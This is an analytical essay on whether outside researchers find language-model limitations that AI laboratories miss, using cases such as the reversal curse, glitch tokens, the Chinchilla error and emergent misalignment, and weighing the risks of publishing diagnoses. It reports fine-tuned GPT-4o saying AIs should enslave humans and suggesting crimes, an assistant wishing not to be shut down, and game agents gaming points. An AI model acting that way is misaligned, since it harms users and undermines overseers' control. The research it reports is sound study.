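### Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?

In September 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn that B is A. None of them listed a frontier laboratory as their employer.

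"The Reversal Curse", a 2023 paper, reports that GPT-4 succeeded 79 per cent of the time when asked to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, but only 33 per cent of the time when given the parents it had named and asked for the famous child. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out personal information, which could also explain this result, so the researchers ran another test with invented people. They gave GPT-3 extra training on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. The largest GPT-3 model could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time when the training sentences put the description first, but never when they put the name first. In the name-first case, it gave the right name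 no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and different training settings didn't help.

This may happen because, when A comes before B in a text, the training error includes log p(B | A) but not log p(A | B), so training never directly rewards the model for naming A after reading B. Berglund and colleagues sketched a similar explanation and left a full one to later work. They also found that a model can reverse a fact if the sentence stating it is in its context window.

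Anthropic had published evidence of the same limitation the month before. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how much a single training text contributes to a model's answer. If z is the text and f is the log-probability of the answer, the estimate is roughly

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

where H records how the slopes of the training error change as the weights move. A text has a large positive influence if adding it to the training would make the answer more likely.

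The Anthropic team tested this with an invented fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Training sentences that put the name last strongly influenced the model's ability to complete this sentence, no matter how the team reworded them, but those that put the name first had much less influence. That smaller influence did not change when the team deleted the part about the presidency, so it came from the name alone. The team found the same effect in translation, where swapping the English and Chinese halves of a training text cut its influence on translation into Chinese by at least a factor of ten.

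Grosse and colleagues also proposed a mechanism, in which a model processes its input starting in its lower layers and works out the details of the next word in its upper layers. Training that changes how the model processes George Washington's name as input would therefore not change how it predicts his name as output. They warned that their method captures only small changes around a model's final weights, so it might miss some kinds of learning.

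In *Physics of Language Models*, a third team, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), trained models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people. Allen-Zhu worked at Meta and Li at a university in Abu Dhabi. Their models could not identify a person from details such as a date and place of birth unless the training text had put those details before the name. The two circulated their paper inside Meta on 18 September and released it publicly on 25 September. Berglund's group of outsiders published between those dates, on 21 September.

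Three teams using different methods reached the same finding within about two months, a good example of multiple discovery. The teams weren't completely isolated from each other, since Berglund and colleagues thank Roger Grosse, the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments. Two of the Berglund group had noticed the effect during an earlier project, but they don't give a date, so it is unclear which team saw it first. Researchers who edited facts inside a model had already found hints of the effect, because their edits worked in only one direction.

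The reversal curse is therefore weak evidence that outsiders find limitations that laboratories miss. It also doesn't show that the laboratories had long known about the limitation, because the Anthropic team called it "surprising". Two members of Berglund's group contributed to an information hazard review of their paper before it came out. By then Anthropic's paper was already public, so withholding the basic effect would have concealed very little.

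Partial remedies followed quickly. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Meta's Llama scored zero. In March 2024, *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, by Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta, proposed training a model on every text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact. The sentence about Daphne Barrington would also appear as something like "'A Journey Through Time' director the is Daphne Barrington". The paper reported that the method greatly improved performance on reversal tasks with the same computing power. Allen-Zhu had found the problem himself, so Meta would probably have looked for a remedy without Berglund's paper.

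### SolidGoldMagikarp

Glitch tokens, which are strings of letters that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not handle, are better evidence that outsiders have found limitations the laboratories had missed. In early February 2023, two people on a training programme for AI safety research described them in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* as a "previously undocumented failure mode" (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023). A model given one of these strings might insult the user. On OpenAI's test page, many of them also made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt, even with a setting that should have made every answer identical.

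Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found the tokens by accident, as they explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. They were grouping tokens with similar embeddings when they looked at the tokens nearest the centre of all 50,257 embeddings. They recognised these tokens because the same ones had kept appearing at the centres of unrelated groups.

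The oddest glitch token was " SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a prolific Reddit poster. Before training a model, engineers use a sample of text to build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It gives common strings their own tokens. If the engineers then train the model on different text, some of those strings may hardly appear. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes glitch tokens as present in the vocabulary but "nearly or fully absent in training", and reports that researchers have seen them in many models.

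If a token never appears in the text a model is trained on, the training error doesn't correct the token's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to read it. When a user types that token, the model has to continue from numbers it never learned to interpret.

On 14 February, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched, although they could still get strange behaviour from the older models on OpenAI's test page. The timing suggests that OpenAI learned about the problem from their post, but the company might already have known about it as a minor fault and fixed it only when it became embarrassing. Its engineers had the tokenizer and the training text, and could have found the tokens by counting how often each one occurred, but no public document shows that they did.

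This is fairly good evidence that the discovery was new, but the laboratories could still have known about it privately. The discovery was also very specific. Anyone could test it by typing a word into GPT-3, and its cause explained little about why language models fall short of people.

### How players taught GPT-3 to multiply

Outsiders have also found a remedy for a weakness that a laboratory had already described. OpenAI reported in its GPT-3 paper that the model was poor at multiplication. According to Gwern, early users of GPT-3 and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it, found in July 2020 that they could get around this by writing a dialogue in which a fictional character worked through the problem step by step.

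Suppose a model is asked to multiply 47 by 23. A model that has to answer at once must do the whole calculation before it writes its first token. If it first writes that 47 × 20 is 940 and 47 × 3 is 141, it can read both numbers in its context window and only has to add them to get 1,081. Writing these intermediate results doesn't change the model's weights, but it gives the model more computing steps and a place to keep the results.

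In January 2022, about 18 months after the players' discovery, Google researchers published the best-known paper on the method, which they called chain-of-thought prompting. Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the GPT-3 paper had come out 19 months before Google's. He concludes that a publicly released model had been much more capable than people thought, and that companies may be unable to measure everything a model can do before they release it. However, the GPT-3 enthusiasts had known about this capability for most of those 19 months.

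The general idea was older than GPT-3. In 2017, DeepMind researchers trained models to write out their reasoning before answering algebra problems. The players discovered that GPT-3 could do something similar without extra training if a user asked in the right way.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its staff already knew about the players' trick in July 2020. OpenAI ran the service that the players used, and it could have seen the trick in its own tests and thought it too minor to publish. Citations don't help much either, because, as Merton observed, a scientific idea can become so familiar that people stop mentioning where it came from. This is especially likely when an idea spreads through forums and games, so a laboratory paper that doesn't credit the players may still draw on what they found.

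For someone worried about information hazards, this case is more troubling than glitch tokens because hobbyists found the remedy, which was easy to try and made a released model more capable. Reasoning models later used the same principle much more extensively.

### The error in Chinchilla

Patel used DeepMind's Chinchilla formula to argue that bigger models would still need more data to learn than people do. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found that DeepMind had fitted the formula incorrectly.

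DeepMind had trained more than 400 models to find out how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. It estimated the answer in three ways. Two of them gave about 20 tokens for every weight, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The third was the formula that Patel used, which adds a size term, A/N^α, and a data term, B/D^β, to a fixed error, E. It gave about 70. A model with 70 billion weights would be trained on 1.4 trillion tokens at the lower ratio and 4.9 trillion at the higher one.

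Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have DeepMind's data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they rebuilt part of it from a chart in DeepMind's paper. Each point's position showed a model's size and the computing power used to train it, and the point's colour showed the model's error. They fitted the same formula to 240 of these points.

| | E | A | α | B | β | Best number of tokens per weight |
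|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's fit | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 | About 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' fit | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 | About 20 |

DeepMind also gave an implausibly narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for a number that depends on α and β. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

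The main cause was that the fitting program stopped before it had found the best fit. The program adjusts the formula's constants until further changes hardly reduce the error. DeepMind had averaged the error over all its models instead of adding it up, which made each measured improvement hundreds of times smaller. DeepMind also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper's text. At 100 billion tokens, that alone makes the data term about 13 per cent too large.

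After Epoch AI published the first version of its analysis, one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the program had stopped early. This is unusually strong evidence that the people who wrote the paper had not known. DeepMind probably did not leave the error in place to mislead competitors, because it published the better answer in the same paper, using its other two methods. It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic had noticed the mistake earlier while making their own private estimates.

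The error was a flaw in an analysis, not a limitation of language models. It did little practical harm, because DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with the right ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that DeepMind's advice on dividing computing power held up well. Patel's argument still holds too. With the corrected values of α and β, an infinitely large model would need about 7 times less data, rather than 8.5 times less.

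Researchers were still finding problems with these methods in 2026. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in the method that compares models trained with equal computing power, one of the two that had seemed sound. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines the formula-fitting method, which it describes as still widely used. The usual procedure starts the fitting program from 4,500 sets of constants and keeps the best result, but the choice of starting points has no theoretical basis.

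### Bad code and a bad character

The best recent evidence that outsiders can surprise a laboratory comes from an experiment on how learning something narrow changes a model's behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues, including Owain Evans, who had also managed the reversal curse project, published it in February 2025. They studied fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model extra training on a small set of examples.

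Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not mention it. Then they asked the model about other things. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AIs are inherently superior to humans and should enslave them. None of the training examples were about philosophy or ruling the world.

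Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions or interests of the people it is supposed to serve. In another version of the experiment, the user said they wanted insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model did not become malicious. So the harm seemed to come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

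Before publishing, the group also tried to measure how surprising the result was. They showed other researchers a long list of possible results with the real ones mixed in, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. This is better evidence than asking people who already know the result, since many will feel that they could have predicted it.

The size of the original effect is open to dispute. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on questions the group had selected. On questions it had fixed in advance, the figure was 5.7 per cent, hardly more than the 5.2 per cent for a version of GPT-4o trained to go along with harmful requests. A freely downloadable model from Alibaba did so only 4 or 5 per cent of the time on either set.

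Later experiments leave little doubt that the effect is real, but they suggest that insecure code is a fairly weak way to produce it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports examples. The models answered each of 168 questions about other subjects eight times, and gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time.

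### OpenAI's follow-up

Four months after Betley's paper, OpenAI published a study of the effect, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. In it, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote that Betley's group had "discovered" the effect, and twice called it surprising. They repeated the code experiment and then trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Every kind made the model broadly misaligned. After training on incorrect car advice, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

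Training on subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. Because a reward gives the model much less information than a full example answer, Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that training was strengthening something already in the model.

To find out what that was, they compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into simpler patterns, each of which ideally corresponds to one idea. Out of 2.1 million patterns, they picked the 1,000 that had increased most on their test questions. They then strengthened or weakened each pattern directly:

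h ← h + s·d

Here h is the model's activity in a middle layer, d is the direction of the pattern, and s sets how strongly to add the pattern, or to remove it if s is negative. The researchers looked for patterns that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned versions behave better when removed. They identified ten, and the most powerful corresponded to what they called a "toxic persona". Before answering, some of the reasoning models wrote about taking on a "bad boy persona".

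On this account, the model had already learned from its main training text to imitate unpleasant characters, and fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice made it more likely to play one. OpenAI also found that when a model had been trained on insecure code, training it on 200 good examples was enough to remove the misalignment in its tests. The toxic persona pattern sometimes became more active before those tests detected any bad behaviour, so the researchers suggested using it as an early warning.

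Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this explanation on four freely downloadable models. By adjusting individual patterns, they made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the same patterns, and found many stories about villains and domination.

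### Had anyone at a laboratory seen it coming?

Anthropic had part of the explanation 18 months before Betley's group described the behavior. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues studied answers in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant sounded like a dangerous AI. One answer expressed a wish not to be shut down. The training texts that most influenced that answer were largely science fiction about humanlike machines. The team concluded that the assistant was probably imitating characters in its training data.

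Anthropic also had the materials for the experiment, since Betley's group adapted its code examples from a 2024 study led by Evan Hubinger, who works there. But nobody at Anthropic seems to have predicted in public that training a model on insecure code would make it act maliciously in unrelated conversations.

OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that it had not known. Its researchers credited the outsiders, called the result surprising and put considerable work into explaining it. The company sells fine-tuning, so it had good reason to warn customers if it knew that a few thousand bad examples could make their models malicious. In an April 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model than GPT-4o. If OpenAI knew of a way to prevent the effect before February, it did not use it successfully in that model.

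The study is evidence only of what the people who wrote it knew, and a colleague might have seen something similar without telling them. There is even less public evidence of what Google DeepMind knew. Even so, there is strong evidence that the symptom was a new finding. The evidence is much weaker for the cause, because Anthropic had found part of it in 2023 and OpenAI worked out much of the rest.

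Evans offered a broader explanation than OpenAI's. Fine-tuning rewards a model for acting maliciously in one area, and nothing in that training pushes it to stay well behaved elsewhere. Catastrophic forgetting has a similar cause. Evans's explanation covers why fine-tuning can damage a model's good behaviour, but not why the model becomes malicious in other areas instead of just getting worse at its tasks. OpenAI's persona patterns help explain why it becomes malicious.

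### Why the clear cases are narrow

The cases differ in how firmly they show that the laboratories had missed something.

| Finding | What the outsiders supplied | Best sign of what laboratories knew | Evidence of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal curse | A direct test of the symptom | Anthropic had published related evidence a month earlier | Weak |
| Glitch tokens | The symptom | ChatGPT apparently changed soon after the post | Fairly good |
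| Step-by-step prompting | A remedy | DeepMind had trained models to show their reasoning in 2017 | Moderate |
| Chinchilla error | The symptom and part of the cause | A DeepMind author confirmed the main mistake | Strong for the paper's authors |
| Emergent misalignment | The symptom | OpenAI credited the outsiders and called it surprising | Strong for the symptom |

In 2026, ARC Prize gave GPT-5.6 Sol a low score. As with emergent misalignment, outsiders found a surprising result and OpenAI worked out part of the cause.

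All of these findings were specific enough to test. A sceptic could type in a glitch token, reverse a question about a celebrity's mother or refit the Chinchilla formula. None was a general account of why language models fall short of human intelligence, like the ones Marcus and Byrnes have proposed.

Outsiders may be better at finding narrow faults because they can use the public models, are free to try strange things, and need little computing power for a small experiment. But narrow findings are also the only ones that anyone can easily prove they made first. OpenAI could repeat Betley's experiment within months, whereas researchers still disagree about whether Marcus correctly explained in 2018 why neural networks generalise poorly. If an outsider has already published a correct diagnosis of that kind, it might not yet be recognised as a discovery.

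## Can an outside diagnosis still change what a laboratory does?

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 did not learn from experience. In January 2026 Jerry Tworek, one of its vice-presidents, left to work on that problem, after the company's leaders had reportedly refused him the computing power and staff he wanted. A company can evidently know about a limitation and still put little effort into fixing it, so an outsider who tells the company nothing new might still affect how hard it tries.

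People who want outsiders to be careful argue that an outside diagnosis can still influence a laboratory in several ways. Even a very rich company can fully pursue only a limited number of ideas. Colleagues come to share a sense of which ideas are promising and which would be embarrassing to pursue, and specialists tend to look for answers within their own specialty. Public debate could then affect which ideas get tried. A researcher at a laboratory might know of dozens of possible reasons why models fall short of people, and a single blog post is unlikely to convince them of any one. But if everyone they follow online is discussing memory, they might try a memory experiment next, and many small influences like this could add up.

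### The queue for computing power

The best evidence for limited attention concerns OpenAI. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, draws on ten current and former employees. It describes how researchers apply to senior executives for computing credits before they can start a project. Several people close to the company said researchers who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to find out whether an idea worked. A former senior employee felt like a "second-class citizen to the main bets".

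Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed this. He said that long-term research received most of the company's computing power, and that hundreds of projects went beyond any single product. Both accounts could be true, because research on language models can be long-term too.

A laboratory may also have good reasons to leave a known limitation unfixed. Suppose it replaces its main model every few months. If each customer's copy kept learning, the laboratory would have to store thousands of different models, and every customer would have to teach each new version from scratch. Improving the next version for everybody might be more valuable.

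### Fashion and tunnel vision

In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek said that all the major laboratories were improving the same transformer technology and that their products barely differed. He blamed competition, rigid team boundaries that make collaboration hard, and pay so high that researchers will not risk their jobs on an unlikely idea. Sutskever, another former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint two months before Tworek left the company.

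Laboratory leaders have also mocked people who disagreed with them. In a Fortune essay (2025), a critic of scaling (improving models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more data) recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writing "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". But models have improved a lot since that essay came out, so some of what looks like groupthink may have been good judgment.

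Some laboratories are also exploring alternatives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, to study new designs. Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build large models that simulate the world. Its chief executive, Hassabis, thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

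Tunnel vision is harder to test, and Tworek's history counts against it because he noticed the limits of the method he specialized in. He led the work on OpenAI's reasoning models and at first expected scaling up reinforcement learning to lead directly to AGI. When the results were weaker than he had hoped, he decided that models would also need continual learning and the ability to take in more than text.

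The evidence that outside criticism nudges laboratories is mixed. People at the laboratories talked more about continual learning after Patel's essay, but some of them had already been working on it for years. The evidence is clearer for public tests. Several laboratories began to report ARC scores, and a low score on the third version of the test prompted OpenAI's engineers to read their model's failed games. An essay could have the same effect even if no one could show it.

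People who oppose faster AI progress believe that the laboratories are making a serious mistake, so they must think they understand AI better in at least one respect. This does not reliably support the more ambitious claim that they should also expect some of their ideas about building AI to be better. A person can see that a factory is dangerous without knowing how to raise its output, and many of the people who worried about AI early on expected progress to come from logic and theory, so deep learning surprised them.

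### LeCun: predict the gist

Yann LeCun, David Silver and Tworek each had a diagnosis of language models' limitations while working at a large AI company, and left to act on it elsewhere. LeCun was already publicly criticizing language models in 2023. Before he left Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs."

His alternative is called JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. A language model predicts the next token itself. JEPA first turns its input into a summary and then predicts the summary of what comes next. If x is the start of a video and y is the part that follows, training tries to reduce

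error = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

where E is the network that summarises and P is the network that predicts. If the video shows a tree in the wind, the program can learn that the branches will sway without having to predict the position of every leaf. There is a trap in this, because a network that summarised every video with the same numbers would have no error at all and would have learned nothing. Engineers therefore have to add something that prevents it.

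LeCun developed this approach inside Meta, and a robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had never seen. His new company, AMI Labs, wants models that predict the results of an action in any field, so that an agent can plan before it acts. Transformer reports that the company raised more than $1 billion without plans to earn revenue.

LeCun had other reasons to be unhappy at Meta. In an interview summarised by the trade publication Capacity, he alleged that the company had "fudged" some test results for its Llama 4 models, and described internal conflict and the loss of talented staff. He might have left even if Meta had agreed with him about language models.

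### Silver: learn without human examples

David Silver worked at DeepMind from its early days and helped build AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Kahn (2026) reports in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver called language models powerful but constrained by what people already know, on a Google DeepMind podcast in April 2025. He wanted AI systems that would "figure things out for themselves".

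AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol illustrates this problem. The move was so unusual that expert commentators took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. If those experts had been scoring AlphaGo's moves during training, as people often score a chatbot's answers, they would probably have marked this one down, and the program would have learned to avoid it.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, trains agents by trial and error in simulated worlds, without human examples. In City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that "has provided an amazing shortcut", and says systems that learn for themselves would be more like a renewable fuel. He told friends he wanted to get back to the "awe and wonder" of hard problems, according to a person who knows his thinking. When he launched the company, he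 wrote that work on language, video and code was "in good hands" without him.

That sounds more like a wish for independence than a quarrel. Google invested in Ineffable, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company also runs on Google's computers. The computing contract is weak evidence of Google's opinion, because Google rents computers to many companies. But the investment suggests that Google thought Silver's approach might work, even if it didn't want to make that approach its main project.

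### Tworek: learn all the time

Tworek's case is the best evidence of how a laboratory treats a diagnosis held by one of its own leaders. People close to him told the newspaper that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his appeals for more resources, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. People familiar with it said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising.

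So Pachocki could have accepted that the models lacked continual learning and still rejected Tworek's way of adding it. An outsider who only told Pachocki that the models lacked it would have added nothing to that argument, but good experimental evidence about Tworek's method might have settled it. OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in the months after Tworek left, so Pachocki's choice was at least reasonable, though Tworek may still be right about what has to come next.

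Tworek, who founded Core Automation, wants models that need 100 times less data and learn continuously from experience (The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*). The company plans to automate as much of its own research as it can, and to replace both the transformer and the usual training methods (The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*). In August 2026 it was seeking up to $500 million, and Axios (2026) reported that it had by then attracted significant talent from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

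### Did they leave for the money?

Investors gave all three founders very large sums, or seemed ready to. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion before it had a product. *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes investors queueing to invest in Core Automation when it was a few weeks old. A founder who needs such investors has good reason to call the established method a dead end. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, joked that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding.

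The available funding let these people act on their opinions, but it explains when they acted better than it explains the opinions, which at least two of them had already stated in public. LeCun's slide about "doomed" models is from March 2023, and Silver's podcast came out seven months before Ineffable was registered. The case is weaker for Tworek, who gave his fullest public explanation only after he had left, although the dispute with Pachocki suggests that he already held the view.

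All three knew their companies' leaders personally and had outstanding records, yet none of them persuaded the company to make their approach its main one. This makes it less likely that a blog post could. But each diagnosis did draw people and money to work outside the company. Four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues had joined him by September 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). An outsider's argument might matter in the same way, by helping to persuade someone to leave or an investor to fund the work.

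### How much does one more researcher matter?

An invented example helps to show the size of a nudge. Suppose a gap would take 100 researchers 24 months to close, and that the time falls with the square root of their number, because extra people partly repeat each other's work or wait for the same results. With n researchers the time in months is

T(n) = 24 × √(100/n)

Adding one researcher to the original 100 reduces T from 24 months to about 23.88, which saves about 3.6 days. With 200 researchers, T is about 17 months, a saving of 7 months. If a post has only a one in a hundred chance of bringing in one more researcher, it saves 52 minutes on average. A thousand such posts might bring in ten people and save 34 days.

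Nobody has measured these numbers for continual learning or any other gap, so the table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | One more researcher saves | Doubling the number saves |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.6 days | 7.0 months |
| Time falls in proportion to the number of researchers | 7.2 days | 12.0 months |
| Time falls with the fourth root of the number | 1.8 days | 3.8 months |
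| Ten researchers at the start instead of 100 | 34 days | 7.0 months |
| The new people arrive halfway through | 1.8 days | 3.5 months |

How much a single recruit helps depends most on how many people are already working on the problem. One more person hardly matters to a full team at a large laboratory, but a person who joins ten others saves more than a month. A diagnosis could therefore matter more if it sent people to a problem that hardly anyone was working on.

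The formula also assumes that the new researcher was not doing other useful work. Suppose AGI needs two gaps closed, each with 100 people working on it and 24 months to go. If a post persuades one researcher to switch from the second team to the first, the first team finishes 3.6 days early and the second about 3.7 days late. Because AGI needs both gaps closed, the post delays it by about 3.7 days. A false diagnosis could also cause a delay by drawing people away from the real problem.

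A diagnosis could change more than the speed of a laboratory's progress. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that AI built more like the brain "might be pretty dangerous". Language models pick up roughly normal human values from the text they learn from, and developers can build on those. A system that learns only by pursuing a reward doesn't start with such values. OpenAI once trained agents to race boats in a video game, and they drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. An essay that persuaded a laboratory to abandon language models might make its next system harder to control, even if that system arrived no sooner.

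### Who else is reading?

A post about language models' weaknesses also reaches people outside the frontier laboratories, most obviously at smaller companies, which can organise themselves around one diagnosis. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million to build systems that learn from far less data, based on an estimate that people are 100,000 to a million times more efficient than current models. The Decoder reports that the company might even replace gradient descent, the method of gradually adjusting weights to reduce error that is used to train nearly every model. A company like this has few researchers and no large existing product to protect, so its situation is closer to the ten-person row in the table.

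Flapping Airplanes didn't necessarily learn the diagnosis from a recent critic, because Lake's group compared human and machine learning in 2016 and OpenAI acknowledged the inefficiency in 2020. Such a company would learn very little from another essay describing the inefficiency, but a convincing explanation of the cause might be more useful to it than to OpenAI, because Flapping Airplanes could redirect its entire staff within a week.

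The concern is different for developers of freely downloadable models. A frontier laboratory that learns a dangerous method can at least delay a release or restrict who uses it, but nobody can recall a model that uses the method once anyone can download it. The same concern came up in the thread about "chilling out" in 2028.

AI systems can also read obscure posts, which weakens the defence that hardly anyone will. At four tokens for every three words, 10,000 essays of 2,000 words would come to about 27 million tokens, roughly what one model used in a single run of the vending-machine test. A laboratory could easily afford to have a model read every neglected essay on the limits of language models and list the best ideas. Picking the right idea is harder than finding all of them, and when models designed tests of AI in 2026, METR's staff found nothing useful among them. But the posts stay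 online, and the models that search them are getting better.

Pachocki's forecast about machines finding simple insights implies that the same improvement could also make silence less valuable. Marblestone pointed out that a scaled-up language model could work as a researcher and so might invent a way to learn continually, but he doubted this would happen soon.

### What secrecy costs

Paul Christiano, who led a safety team at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, argued in a July 2023 post that publishing what existing language models can and cannot do would reduce the danger from AI, even if it also attracted more investment. He focused on agents built on language models, which he thought were a comparatively safe way to build powerful AI because they work through steps written in ordinary language that people can inspect. He also worried that if everyone neglected agents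 for years, somebody would eventually improve them all at once, leaving little time to prepare. He added that developers and governments are less likely to take precautions if they underestimate AI.

Christiano was not a neutral observer, since METR began as a team at his organisation and publishes this kind of information. His argument also depends on agents' written reasoning being a fair record of what they are doing. The argument is strongest for measurements, though he also meant it to cover small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from test results. He was not defending the publication of a new way to train models.

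Making a diagnosis public is useful partly because others can correct it. LeCun presented his formula for compounding errors in public, so Sinha's group could test its assumptions and show where they failed. A safety researcher who had believed the formula and kept it private might have continued to expect AI to fail at long tasks, and prepared for the wrong kind of AI. Patel's essay also drew a detailed objection from Greenblatt. Random Developer's secret idea got no such test, so even its author has little reason to be confident in it.

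As a compromise, some people suggest having a small trusted group read sensitive ideas in private. This would catch some errors, but the group could easily get more requests than it could handle, and its members might share the same blind spots. Fewer people also work on safety than on making AI more capable, so safety research loses more when its researchers cannot build on each other's results.

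### Publishing a symptom, a cause or a remedy

A symptom of a model's limitation is usually the safest thing to publish. The model's developers have probably seen it already, and forecasters and safety researchers may need a reliable description of it. The main risk is drawing attention to the problem, which a well-made test such as ARC does more effectively than a complaint. Someone who turns a vague weakness into a popular benchmark may therefore influence the laboratories more than someone who writes about it.

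Identifying a cause can change more, because it can redirect people who are already working on the problem. In another invented example, 100 researchers are split equally among four explanations of forgetting. Only one is right, and the 25 people working on it need 24 months. If an outsider publishes convincing evidence against the other three, all 100 can work on the right one. By the square-root rule, four times as many people need half the time, so the outsider saves 12 months with no new hires.

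An unsupported guess could have the opposite effect. If the outsider proposed a fifth explanation that was wrong, and the laboratory spread its staff evenly over all five, only 20 people would work on the right one, and they would need almost 27 months. Both results assume that the laboratory takes the outsider seriously, which it has much more reason to do when it has an experiment to repeat.

Publishing a tested remedy can save other people most of the work of finding one. This is especially risky when the remedy takes little effort to apply, as step-by-step prompting did. Publication can't be undone once others have the remedy, while someone who withholds it can still publish later.

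Even so, a remedy that worked in one system may not work in another. A laboratory that wanted to use Sutton's method of resetting units in a language model would have to pay for an experiment to find out whether it worked there.
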